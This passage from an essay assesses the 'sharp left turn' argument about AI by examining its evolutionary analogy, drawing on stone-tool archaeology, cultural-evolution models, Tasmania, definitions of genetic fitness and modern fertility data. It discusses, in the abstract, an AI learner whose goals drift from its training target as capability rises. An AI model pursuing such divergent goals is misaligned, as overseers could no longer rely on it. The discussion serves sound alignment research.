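Pope's explanation depends on knowledge surviving from one generation to the next. Stone tools provide the longest record of whether it did. The oldest known ones come from Kenya and are about 3.3 million years old. The next oldest, called Oldowan tools, are mostly sharp flakes struck from a larger stone. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps in the dates of African Oldowan sites and found none long enough to suggest that people had lost the knowledge of how to make tools.

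Over the same period, the tools hardly became more complex. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured how complicated tool-making was by counting the separate procedures each method involved. To estimate what individuals could achieve without building on earlier generations' work, they used tools made by other primates, tools made by inexperienced people, and stones flaked at random. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results:

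| Period | Procedures per method |
|---|---|
| Estimate without cumulative culture | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 million to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

This seems to be a problem for a simple version of Pope's account. If people passed down tool-making for over a million years, they could pass on learning and yet made little progress. But people could also have kept reinventing any tool that a beginner can work out, so the unbroken record may be weaker evidence of copying than it seems. Later tools are better evidence, because experiments with modern people indicate that many late hand-axes and stone-tipped spears are hard or impossible to learn to make alone or just by watching, according to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*.

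Stone tools also preserve only part of what people knew. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025), Colagè and d'Errico examined 103 Stone Age practices, including burial, poisons, glue and sea crossings. They judged the simplest way of learning that would have been enough to pass each one on, then revised about 12% of their scores after consulting specialists. In their judgment, the most common way from about 2 million to 400,000 years ago was watching an expert who deliberately slowed down or exaggerated the movements. Between 400,000 and 300,000 years ago, explaining while demonstrating became the most common.

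Colagè and d'Errico found no abrupt change, and consider this incompatible with the idea that a single biological change produced the modern mind. Their result counts against a sudden jump in the accuracy of copying. But because they inferred how people taught from what people made, they cannot show that better teaching came first and caused better tools. People could equally have had to teach better because tools had become harder to make.

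Other animals copy each other too, and a few may accumulate improvements. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* reports that chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stones for over 4,000 years. It also describes bighorn sheep that didn't migrate when people first moved them to new areas. Over decades, their descendants migrated further and became better at reaching fresh grass as it grew higher up the mountains. *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science* cites a review of 50 years of research on Japanese macaques that wash sweet potatoes. The review concluded that the macaques have a simple form of cumulative culture.

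A study of young wild chimpanzees, *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees*, argues that animals differ from humans mainly in how accurately they copy and how often they invent and spread new behaviour. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* describes the animal evidence as limited and contested. It reports a tournament of learning strategies, in which those that spent effort on improving existing behaviour generally did badly when little improvement had yet accumulated. If the same is true in nature, a species capable of accumulating knowledge might still gain little from starting to do so.

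### Kulveit's 128 bits

On Pope's account, nearly everything an animal learned used to die with it, so the first species that could save this learning gained a huge resource. Kulveit thinks this history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways to pass things on besides genes. The young imitate their parents, hormones affect them before birth, and beavers inherit dams. Evolution keeps producing such channels because they are useful, so it would be surprising if a large gain of this kind had gone unused.

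Kulveit's main example is mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. About 10% of the neurons in certain areas of a monkey's cortex are mirror neurons, which Kulveit takes as evidence of a large capacity for imitation. If monkeys could already have passed on more of what they learned, doing so was probably not worthwhile. Something else must have changed to make it worthwhile.

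Some of these channels could not carry a growing body of knowledge. Inheriting a dam does not teach a beaver how to design a better one, and imitating a movement does not teach an animal why it works. In a comment on Kulveit's post, Jacob Cannell objects that none of the channels can convey much general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. He argues that civilization could arise only if enough new knowledge survived the deaths of each generation.

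Kulveit answers that language differs from a wider channel because it can make better use of capacity that already exists. Old telephone wires could carry far more data than voice calls used, and adding a modem at each end produced a jump in data transmission without replacing the wire. Similarly, people have taught apes some sign language, which the apes learned with the brains they already had. He thinks a group of wild apes that learned it might gain an advantage and keep it.

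He also imagines a world in which a human ancestor who repeats a certain string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. In ordinary computer text, 128 bits is 16 characters, so almost any channel could carry the string. Finding it is the hard part, because there are

$$2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$$

possible strings of that length. Our ancestors might have had ample capacity for a million years and then taken off within a few generations of finding the right one. Their brains and their ability to copy would not have changed. Nobody thinks history contained such a spell, but fire, a grammatical rule or a way of organizing trade might have worked a little like it.

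Kulveit's comparison with telephones is compatible with part of Pope's account. A modem increases how much information the same wire carries, so Pope can still say that people began passing on a larger share of what they learned and that this made a large difference. The comparison does more to weaken his claim that the human leap needs no further explanation. If the share rose because somebody found the right content, we would need to know what that content was and whether AI systems could find something comparable.

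Evidence from modern people may not settle this. Kulveit points out that humans have spent about 10,000 generations adapting to life with culture. Human children absorb knowledge unusually well, but perhaps because culture already existed and those who could learn from it had an advantage. He compares this to chihuahuas, which are loyal and harmless because people bred them that way, not because their wolf ancestors had a surplus of those qualities. The social skills of toddlers in the Leipzig comparison with apes might likewise be a result of cumulative culture as well as a cause.

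Kulveit's preferred alternative is that culture became a second evolutionary process. Let $R$ be the average number of new people who pick up an idea from each person who holds it, before that person dies or forgets it. If 1,000 people hold an idea, then after $n$ rounds of copying the number is

$$1000 \times R^n$$

With $R = 0.9$, about 5 people still hold the idea after 50 rounds. With $R = 1.1$, about 117,000 do, if there are that many people to learn it. A small improvement in memory, teaching or contact could turn a population that loses most of its ideas into one that keeps them. Ideas would then vary, compete and spread across many brains at once, and this process would continue after the people involved had died.

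This view supports the speed premise better than the others, because ideas can change many times within one human generation. It also makes a sudden leap more likely than Pope allows. But it gives less support to the picture of an outer loop that builds an inner learner. Kulveit accepts that comparison for genes and brains, but thinks the relation between brains and culture is very different. Selection built the brains, and culture then developed among them, so the rapid growth happened in culture rather than in a learner that selection had designed.

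A commenter under his post draws a different conclusion from the reach premise. The people who reached the Moon relied on knowledge that others had spent centuries collecting, so the commenter reasons that a single person has very limited power to discover new abilities, and that the same is probably true of a single AI.

Pope's larger argument was that if we understand why human ability leapt, and AI development does not share that cause, then we can't infer anything from evolution about how fast AI will progress. Kulveit denies that we understand the cause. He argues that we know too little about culture to rule out a comparison that suggests sudden jumps. He doesn't offer human history as proof of a sharp left turn, and he shares Pope's doubts about many strong conclusions that people draw from it. He also complains that Pope's replies drifted toward a broader claim, that sudden progress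 happens when some large resource is lying unused. That claim is harder to refute, but it is less informative about AI unless Pope can specify the resource.

### What Tasmania lost

Populations can also lose knowledge, and the best-known example is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia around 12,000 years ago, according to *Model 9*, part of an online course on modelling culture. In *Demography and cultural evolution* (2004), Joseph Henrich argues that over about 8,000 years the Tasmanians lost several valuable technologies, probably including bone tools, warm clothing, fishing spears and boomerangs. He thinks this happened because there were too few of them to keep some skills going, not because they were less intelligent than people on the mainland.

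In his model, most people who copy an expert do a little worse than the expert, but a lucky few do better. A large population has more lucky copies, and the next generation can learn from the best of them. Let $\bar z$ be the average level of a skill and $N$ the number of people who share information. The change in each generation is

$$\Delta \bar z = p\,[-\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N)]$$

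Here $\alpha$ is the typical loss in copying, $\beta$ measures how much copies vary, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant of about 0.58. The remaining term, $p$, is the share of learning in which people copy the most skilled person instead of their own parents. The skill improves only if the population exceeds

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - \varepsilon}$$

If $\alpha$ is 7 times $\beta$, that takes about 616 people, and if it is 8 times $\beta$, about 1,670. Sustaining a skill that is slightly harder to copy can therefore take nearly three times as many people.

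Here, too, human capability could start to rise without any change in brains, but the model does not predict a jump at $N^*$. A population that grows past $N^*$ goes from losing the skill slowly to improving it slowly, and each later doubling adds the same small amount to the rate of improvement. A faster rise needs something more, such as contact between groups that have invented different things. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models groups that combine their inventions when they meet, and finds that small increases in population then have disproportionately large effects on the number of inventions people have.

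Some researchers doubt that population size matters this much. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticize the assumption that learners seek out the best expert. If people learn only from their parents, the link between population and complexity disappears. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) adds that the Tasmanian evidence conflicts with the models' predictions, and that no data show that modern behaviour emerged while populations were growing.

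Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that people don't have to copy the best expert every time. In the formula, $p$ changes how fast a skill improves or declines but not the population size at which decline turns into improvement, as long as $p$ is above zero. They cite Aka foragers in Africa, who learn first from their parents but also from great hunters, and laboratory experiments in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. They left Tasmania for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depends on this one example.

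The evidence from living and recent societies is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had more kinds of tools and more complex tools. Other studies by Collard's team found no such link. Henrich and colleagues object that those studies counted only the people in each group, when they should have counted everyone who exchanged information, including people in neighbouring groups.

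This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test on prehistoric people, whose contacts left few traces. A head count can also be a poor measure of population size for this purpose. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows that a large group can behave like a much smaller one when many people learn from one teacher. Population size therefore plausibly explains part of human capability, but Tasmania is weak evidence that it is the main explanation.

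The loss of skills does seem to be important, even apart from population size. *Use it or lose it* models whether Neanderthals in Europe could have kept lighting campfires from wildfires. In the simulations, they lost the practice more often than they retained it, largely because people forget skills they seldom use. A theory of why human capability rose so quickly therefore has to explain how people kept what they knew as well as how they invented more.

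### Where the curve bends

The speed premise depends on when human capability began to rise, because selection can do much more in 300,000 years than in 250. The table combines dates from Key, from Paige and Perreault, from Colagè and d'Errico, and from a timeline that a reader posted under Kulveit's reply, with the familiar dates of industrialization and the Moon landing. It assumes 20 years per generation, which is only a rough guide for our early ancestors.

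| Years ago | Event | Generations since |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools | 165,000 |
| 1.76 million | Early hand-axes | 88,000 |
| 780,000 | Latest likely date for the first use of fire | 39,000 |
| 600,000 | Tool-making passes what beginners can achieve | 30,000 |
| 300,000 | *Homo sapiens* appears | 15,000 |
| 65,000 | Bows and arrows | 3,250 |
| 12,000 | Farming | 600 |
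| 6,000 | Writing | 300 |
| 250 | Industrial revolution begins | About 12 |
| 57 | First people on the Moon | About 3 |

The reader who compiled the timeline considers the appearance of *Homo sapiens* only a moderate step up from other human species, since *Homo sapiens* kept hunting and gathering with similar tools for a very long time. The reader thinks farming is a better candidate for the point where capability began to rise faster, and finds it puzzling that farming arose independently in six places. A shared cause, such as the warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age, might explain the timing without any change in brains.

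Sorting the 103 practices in Colagè and d’Errico's list by date gives a rough measure of the pace before farming.

| Period | New practices | Average per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 600,000 years ago | 18 | 0.07 |
| 600,000 to 100,000 years ago | 33 | 0.7 |
| Last 100,000 years | 52 | 5 |

The pace at which the listed practices appeared rose about tenfold and then nearly eightfold. Archaeologists chose these practices because they seemed important, so the list is not a neutral sample. Older remains also survive less often, although Colagè and d'Errico found no significant link between how well evidence of a practice survives and how early the practice appears. The list suggests that invention was speeding up long before farming began.

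A process that keeps speeding up may have no real bend. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, describe a feedback in which better technology supports more people, who then invent more technology. In a simple version, the percentage growth of technology is proportional to the population $N$, and the population is proportional to technology. This gives

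$$\frac{dN}{dt} = kN^2, \qquad N(t) = \frac{1}{k(T - t)}$$

where $k$ sets the pace and $T$ is the date at which the formula would reach infinity. Real growth must slow before then. Until it does, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if one takes 4,000 years, the next takes 2,000 and the one after that 1,000. A chart of this growth looks almost flat and then shoots up near its right-hand edge. If we cut the chart off earlier and rescale it, the bend moves to the new edge, so its position tells us mostly where the chart ends.

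Soares's flight records can mislead in a similar way. A record belongs to whichever flier is best, so it can be written as

$$\text{record}(t) = \max\big(A,\, H(t)\big)$$

where $A$ is the best that animals can do and $H(t)$ is the best that human machines can do. Even if engineering improves smoothly, the record stays flat until a machine passes the best bird, and then suddenly begins to climb. The kink shows when people overtook birds. It doesn't show that their general ability jumped at that moment.

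The date of the leap still affects whether selection had time to respond. Laland and Brown cite a typical figure of about 25 generations for selection to shift a trait by one standard deviation. The 15,000 generations since *Homo sapiens* appeared contain 600 such periods, so if the leap happened then, it was not too fast for selection to respond. Culture could still have changed faster than genes, but that is a weaker claim than saying selection had no time to respond. Key's evidence that hands and brains evolved alongside tools also suggests that genes kept responding for much of the time before *Homo sapiens* appeared.

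If human capability began to rise quickly with farming, the evidence on whether selection could keep up is mixed. Selection has had about 600 generations to act since then, and Key notes that several herding populations separately evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. This shows that selection could respond to strong, steady pressure on a trait that a simple genetic change could alter. It doesn't show that selection could have kept up with everything else farming changed, or easily reshaped people's motives.

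If the bend came with industry, selection has had only about 12 generations to act, half the time it would typically need to produce a change of one standard deviation. The speed premise is then true in its strongest form. But a bend this late is hard to attribute to better brains, because the people who built the first steam engines had much the same brains as their great-grandparents. They differed in how much they knew, how many of them there were and how easily they could share ideas.

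Soares could reply that better brains came first and made the later changes possible. That is plausible, since no other ape has industrialized. But it would mean that general ability arose thousands of generations before capability rose fastest. The reach premise would then depend on an old change in human minds and the speed premise on a recent change in human societies, so neither change would be an example of a single mind suddenly becoming far more capable.

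## Whether human values left genetic fitness behind, and whether rising capability caused it

However human capability rose, the sharp-left-turn argument also says that human motives stopped serving genetic fitness. Several critics deny this. They point out that there are more than eight billion people and that most adults still have or want children. Yudkowsky and Soares point instead to condoms, sperm banks and falling birth rates. Both sides have most of their facts right, but they are judging by different standards:

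- Species numbers: how many humans there are, compared with other species or with the past.
- Individual reproduction: whether people leave about as many descendants as they could in their circumstances.
- Wanting fitness as such: whether people have the spread of their genes as a goal.

A creature can meet one standard and miss another. A mouse that raises as many pups as it can feed does well on individual reproduction, but it has no concept of fitness and so can't want it. A man obsessed with spreading his genes may be infertile. Value divergence concerns individual reproduction, while the proxy and persistence premises concern wanting fitness as such. None of the premises concerns how numerous the species is.

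### The moth breeder's target

Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that people cannot have strayed from fitness, because it was never the target of selection. Selection acts on traits, and fitness measures how strongly selection favours them.

He imagines breeding moths for a pale colour. One gene has a light variant and a dark variant, and each moth carries two copies. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies, which makes 120 light copies and 80 dark ones. The breeder lets all the light moths breed, three quarters of the mixed ones and half of the dark ones. If each of these passes on 100 copies, the average number of new copies for each old one is

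$$w_{\text{light}} = \frac{3600 + 1800}{120} = 45, \qquad w_{\text{dark}} = \frac{1800 + 800}{80} = 32.5$$

The breeder wanted pale moths, not fit ones. The light variant is fitter because she favoured it, and the two numbers measure how much she did. Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting. In England's polluted cities, dark moths were harder for birds to see, so selection favoured them. When the air got cleaner, selection favoured pale moths again.

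On this view, selection favoured a mixture of desires in people, including desires to have sex, have children and look after them. People still have all of these desires, and the weight each one gets still depends on their surroundings.

Sotala therefore rejects Yudkowsky's claim that modern contraception broke a link that had held until then. He cites *The Anthropology of Childhood* to show that foragers limited their families by killing or neglecting infants. The Ache of Paraguay disposed of about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births recorded during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. Foragers wanted few children because they had to carry the small ones from camp to camp, while farmers wanted many because they could put them to work. Couples who stay childless today may be weighing the same desires their ancestors had and reaching a different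 result.

One commenter accepts most of these facts but replies that reinforcement learning also has shifting objectives. A program such as AlphaGo may be rewarded early in training for a trick that fools weak opponents, but not after they learn the defence. The rewarded tactics keep changing, although the goal is always to win. Similarly, each moth colour spread when it helped moths survive and reproduce, so "survival and reproduction" describes what selection favoured better than either colour does.

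Sotala answers that a Go program is always rewarded for winning, whereas selection can completely reverse what it favours. For example, some bacteria make a toxin along with its antidote. Selection favours making the toxin while other bacteria have no defence, but not once all the survivors are immune. He compares this to rewarding a Go program for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

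The commenter has the stronger argument, because the comparison doesn't quite work. A program rewarded for losing has a new objective, but in both phases the bacteria that spread are the ones that out-reproduce their rivals.

Sotala's other point still stands. He later distinguished a weak form of the evolution argument from a strong one. In the weak form, a motive keeps working the same way when conditions change, whether or not it still has the effects selection favoured it for. He accepts that. In the strong form, human history shows that a learner's behaviour will become unrecognizably different from what it was trained to do. He rejects this because people still do so much of what their ancestors did. His argument therefore supports the proxy premise, because if selection favoured particular desires, then people have those desires and no general drive toward fitness.

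### Counting humans

Jacob Cannell judges evolution's success by results rather than by human motives. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) describes humans as an enormous success by any reasonable measure of what selection favours. In the comments under Kulveit's *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, Cannell compares about 8 billion humans with 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, a ratio of between 27,000 and 80,000 to one. He thinks Soares criticises one detail of the design, that people don't reason about their genes, and overlooks how well the whole design worked.

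Cannell also argues that if intelligence usually led a species to lose interest in reproducing, there might be ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs that had died out, and archaeologists have found none. But a commenter on his post points out that species this intelligent may be rare, in which case the lack of ruins is very weak evidence.

The main objection is that selection favours variants that spread relative to their rivals, and this can reduce the population. A commenter describes a gene that helps its carriers slightly while every copy of it harms the whole species. To put invented numbers on this, let $p$ be the share of animals that carry the gene, and let the average number of offspring per animal be

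$$w_{\text{carrier}} = 1.02 - 0.1p, \qquad w_{\text{other}} = 1 - 0.1p$$

Carriers always do better than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until every animal has it. By then each animal leaves only 0.92 offspring on average. A population of one million would shrink to about 15,000 in another 50 generations, even though selection had favoured the gene all along. So we can't tell from a species' population size whether its members are serving their genes.

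Cannell replies that selection also acts between groups, so a gene that ruins its population tends to disappear with it. He adds that the exact definition of fitness hardly matters when humans have done so well. His critics answer that selection among variants within a species is far stronger than selection between groups.

Byrnes finds some common ground in the same comments by separating two claims. The first is that a learner may not want what its training rewarded, which evolution does illustrate. The second is that the learner will fail catastrophically to produce it. He thinks humans are doing fine by the second test today, but he leaves open what they will do later. Cannell's numbers are good evidence against the claim that human evolution has already ended in disaster for human genes, but not against the claim that people could leave many more descendants and choose not to.

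Katja Grace widens the standard further in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024). She suggests that natural selection in its broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and rocks as well as genes. People may not have families of fifty, but humanity has a decent chance of spreading through the galaxy and lasting a very long time. She finds it odd that urges suited to life 200,000 years ago should lead to that.

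One commenter calls this group selection under another name, and points out that selection will favour individuals who gain on the rest of their group even if they are driving it to extinction. Another is unsurprised that people want to survive and expand, because doing so helps with almost any goal. A third notes that almost everything succeeds by so broad a standard, since even the cold, dead universe at the end of time will persist. Grace's doubt is a fair warning against assuming that humans have failed. But even a rock can meet this standard, so meeting it cannot show whether human motives still do what selection favoured them for.

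### Sperm banks and children without DNA

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to critics of this kind in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that many people want children, but deny that this amounts to wanting genetic fitness. They point out that sperm and egg banks pay donors rather than charging them, that most tyrants have not even tried to have thousands of children, and that people compete much harder for promotions and university places than for the chance to donate.

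A man can evidently have a dozen children through sperm banks without raising any of them, but very few men try. *Ethical sperm donation* cites English records in which 500 anonymous donors had fathered 6,111 children, or about 12 each. These were the donors with ten or more children, so they are not typical.

Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect parents would hesitate at first, but nearly everyone would eventually accept it. The treatment resembles Byrnes's XNA, but here it separates two things parents might want: a healthy child and a child who carries their genes.

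Soares had made the point more starkly in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). Suppose someone offers to kill you and turn your atoms into a machine that spreads your genes as widely as those atoms can. Anyone who wanted fitness above all else should be delighted. He also repeats his challenge about good food, this time using beautiful scenery. He adds that losing your enjoyment of scenery would not make you less attractive to mates, so you could not give that as a reason to refuse.

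Sperm banks provide evidence of what people actually choose, which the thought experiments only predict. Together they make a strong case that hardly anyone wants fitness as such. Cannell objects that people have wanted something close to it for thousands of years. He mentions aristocrats who cared about their bloodlines, and imagines a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin. Their wish for descendants was a much closer proxy for fitness than a taste for sugar, but it was still a proxy if they would have welcomed an heir without DNA. Some of them might have refused, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a few people may really care about their genes.

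Specialists would not expect humans to aim at genetic fitness. According to a comment under Soares's post, biologists before the 1980s often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximize fitness, but treated this as a convenient simplification. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby then helped found evolutionary psychology on the idea that minds contain many separate adaptations for food, mates, kin and so on. If so, no human ancestor ever had the goal of maximizing fitness, and human values did not leave it behind.

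### Small families and later generations

That leaves individual reproduction, where the evidence is demographic. The average woman worldwide had about 5.3 children in 1963 and 3.3 in 1990, and has about 2.2 now, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026) reports that 136 countries and territories are below 2.1 children per woman, the usual figure for population replacement, compared with four in 1950.

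The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the world's fertility may now be below replacement. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that they put the true global replacement rate at about 2.20, because more children die young in some countries and the balance of boys and girls varies. They estimate the world's fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19, while the United Nations puts it at 2.23. They accept that a gap this small could be a measurement error. The table adds national rates from the same two reports and a figure for Africa from the Pew Research Center.

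| Place | Children per woman, recent estimate |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.76 |
| Thailand | 0.87 |
| Colombia | 1.01 |
| Iran | 1.35 |
| Mexico | 1.51 |
| United States | 1.6 |
| Africa | 4.0 |

Whether human values have diverged from genetic fitness depends on whether people could leave more descendants than they do. A low birth rate does not show this by itself, because fitness is relative. At South Korea's rate, each generation is a little over a third the size of the one before, but if every woman in a country has one child, nobody's genes become less common relative to their neighbours'.

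Foragers may sometimes have left more descendants by having fewer children. A mother who tried to carry two infants between camps might have lost both, so the infanticide that Sotala describes need not have reduced her fitness. Some theorists argue on similar grounds that small modern families can increase fitness. Parents with one or two children can spend more on each, so the children grow up richer, and that wealth might eventually give the parents more great-grandchildren than they would have had by raising a large, poor family.

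Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. Swedish registers allowed them to trace these people's descendants up to 2009. They estimated each person's long-term fitness as

$$F = \sum_i r_i V_i$$

Here $V_i$ is the number of children that descendant $i$ could expect to have after 2009, given their age, sex and existing children. The weight $r_i$ is the share of the descendant's genes inherited from the original person, which is 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild and so on.

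The evidence supported half of the theory. People from small families did better at school, were more likely to go to university and earned more, and some of these advantages reached the great-grandchildren of the original parents. The advantages were greatest in families that started out well off. But they did not lead to more descendants. Beyond the first generation, people from small families were no more likely to survive childhood or marry, and they did not have more children.

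The people in the study had 1.7 children on average. Those who had more children had higher long-term fitness, with a correlation of 0.84 and no levelling off even in the largest families. On average, the people studied therefore had far fewer children than would have maximized their fitness.

The study covers one generation from one part of a country with a generous welfare state, and it has no genetic data. Its fitness estimates also assume that Swedish birth and death rates will stay at their 2009 levels. Bolund et al. (2017) contrast it with findings that point the other way, so studies of more countries would help. Still, it directly tests the best argument that small families serve genetic fitness, and its results contradict that argument.

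This also weakens Sotala's claim that nothing has broken. He may be right that people weigh children against other things much as foragers did. If so, that weighing was once compatible with leaving many descendants, but in twentieth-century Sweden it led people to forgo much of the fitness they could have had, which is value divergence even if no motive has changed.

Goodman and colleagues describe a theory by Hillard Kaplan that would explain the Swedish result. In this theory, selection gave people a desire for wealth and status because these once helped their children to survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on education and careers, while nearly all children survive anyway. People still have fewer children in order to gain status, even though status no longer leads to more descendants.

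Soares's condom example suggests that sex failed as a proxy for genetic fitness because contraception separated it from reproduction. In Kaplan's theory, the proxy that failed was success, which wage labour separated from reproduction. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists both among the competing explanations.

The timing partly supports Kaplan. Mothers in the Uppsala study had their first child at an average age of under 25, so most of those births came well before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. Couples had older methods of birth control, but they also needed a reason to use them.

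### Beetles and bottles

Human values did diverge from genetic fitness, as measured by individual reproduction. Cases where only the divergence or only the rise in capability occurred make it easier to judge whether rising capability caused the divergence.

Jewel beetles that try to mate with beer bottles are a case of behavior diverging from genetic fitness without a rise in capability. Gwynne and Rentz, who observed the beetles in Australia, suggested in *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983) that small bumps on the brown glass add to the attraction by reflecting light as the pits on a female's wing cases do.

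WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) describes how the researchers then set out four bottles as a test. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males mounted them, and none left until the researchers removed it. The bottles had long been dry and the males did not gather at the open end, so beer was not the attraction. One male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals. David Rentz recalled in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* that ants had dragged beetles off the more attractive bottles and left pieces of them on the ground.

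The males identified mates by a proxy, looking for something brown, shiny and dimpled. This worked until they encountered something browner and shinier, and it then failed even though the males had not become any cleverer.

The sharp-left-turn argument is about a learner whose own abilities rise, and the beetles' abilities played no part in their being fooled. Human capability did play a part, since people made the bottles, but a natural object just like a bottle would have fooled the beetles equally well.

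The beetles also show that a failed proxy can do limited damage. Darryl Gwynne told Live Science that males need little energy to produce sperm, so an occasional mistake does them little harm, and that he had never heard of a female making one. A male that wastes an afternoon on a bottle may lose little fitness unless ants kill him, whereas a person who puts a career before a family for twenty years may lose much more.

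### Growing abilities, growing families

Before birth rates fell, human capability rose with no sign of a break with fitness. There were probably about 5 million people when farming began, some 12,000 years ago. By 1950 there were 2.49 billion, according to StatisticsTimes, roughly 500 times as many. Over that period people learned to write, cross oceans, vaccinate and fly.

The growth was slower than it sounds. At 20 years to a generation, the average increase was

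$$500^{1/600} \approx 1.010$$

or about 1% per generation. That means the average woman had only about 2.02 children who lived to become parents themselves. Many more were born, but hunger and disease killed them. New abilities mostly raised the number of people the land could support, and people filled the space with descendants.

Cannell's critics would point out that population growth does not prove that individuals were acting in ways that increased their genetic fitness. Better evidence comes from studies, cited by Goodman and colleagues, of many traditional societies in which wealthier men had more children. That link has weakened or reversed in modern societies. For most of history, then, a man who pursued wealth was probably also spreading his genes, whether or not he cared about doing so.

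Birth rates fell long after industrial technology arrived. Swedish women kept having four to five children each until the last quarter of the nineteenth century, when Britain had been industrial for about a hundred years. Worldwide, the average woman still had 5.3 children in 1963, two years after the first person orbited the Earth.

The table sets these cases beside each other, judged by individual reproduction.

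| | Motives went on serving fitness | Motives stopped serving fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability did not rise | Jewel beetles before there were bottles | Jewel beetles on bottles; a toddler with lemonade |
| Capability rose | Humans from early farming to the nineteenth century | Low-fertility societies today |

There are examples of values diverging and of values not diverging, both with and without a rise in the learner's own capability. Such a rise is therefore not necessary for value divergence, and thousands of years of it were not sufficient.

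Rising capability could still be a cause. Smoking causes lung cancer, even though some smokers never get it and some people who have never smoked do. The connection is easy to trace in low-fertility societies, where reliable contraception, schooling that lasts into a person's twenties and medicine that keeps nearly every child alive all depend on accumulated knowledge. That fits Byrnes's account in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, where new knowledge creates options that human drives had never faced.

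But the connection seems to depend more on what people invent than on how capable they are. The plough and the smallpox vaccine also came from accumulated knowledge, and they led to larger populations. Birth rates today don't closely follow a country's technical level either. Thailand and Colombia have fewer children per woman than the United States, although they have access to much the same inventions. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered housing costs, economic uncertainty, changing norms and smartphones, and concluded that none of these could explain the decline in birth rates alone. Their own explanation, which they call speculative, is that modern societies make large families expensive and childlessness easy.

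Differences between individuals also count against the idea that greater ability leads people to have fewer children. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compared brothers who had taken the tests given to military conscripts, which removes many differences in upbringing. The study covers only men, and they differ from each other in ability much less than humans differ from chimpanzees. Within that range, men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.58 fewer children than men of average ability, and men in the highest-scoring group had 0.14 more. Birth rates fell because of something that changed for whole societies.

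### Proxies, persistence and speed

This evidence supports the proxy premise. Beetles that try to mate with bottles and toddlers who crave lemonade show that a proxy can fail when surroundings change, even without the reach premise or the speed premise. The proxy premise doesn't imply that every proxy will fail. Parents still look after their children devotedly, and their desire to do so still helps their genes roughly as much as it always did. The desires that no longer reliably promote fitness are mostly those with easy substitutes, such as the desires for sugar and sex, or those that now compete with having children, such as the desire for status.

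Only humans can provide evidence about the persistence premise, because animals such as beetles cannot learn what their urges are for. That evidence covers little time, since biologists introduced the exact concept of inclusive fitness in 1964. But people have known for far longer that children carry on the family line, and some have organized their lives around it. The premise is therefore very well supported for the goal of copying genes as such, and less well supported for the looser goal of having many descendants.

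Outside incentives have not changed people's minds either. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that South Korea spent nearly 270 billion dollars over sixteen years to encourage births without stopping their decline. But the spending was meant to make children more affordable, not to make anyone care about genes.

The speed premise is the weakest explanation of why values diverged. Culture changed faster than genes for thousands of years while reproduction kept pace. In the beetles' case, only their surroundings changed quickly.

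Speed matters more to how long the divergence lasts. Several people in the discussion under Cannell's post expect selection to correct it, as groups with large families come to outnumber the rest. Suppose 1% of a population has twice as many children as everyone else, and all their children inherit the preference. After $n$ generations the group's share is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 2^n}{0.01 \times 2^n + 0.99}$$

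which passes one half after seven generations, or about 200 years. In practice many children of large families choose small ones, which slows the process a great deal, and a preference that passes down through upbringing need not change anyone's genes.

Selection still acts on modern humans. The Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Evolutionary pressures on genes associated with childlessness* reports that people with certain damaging genetic variants are more often childless. But these variants account for less than 1% of the overall likelihood of having no children, much less than social circumstances and choice do.

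If selection eventually produces people who want large families much more strongly, they will still be following a proxy for genetic fitness. They might be the people most eager to accept a healthy child without DNA, even though that child would carry none of their genes.

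## How much each human premise can tell us about AI

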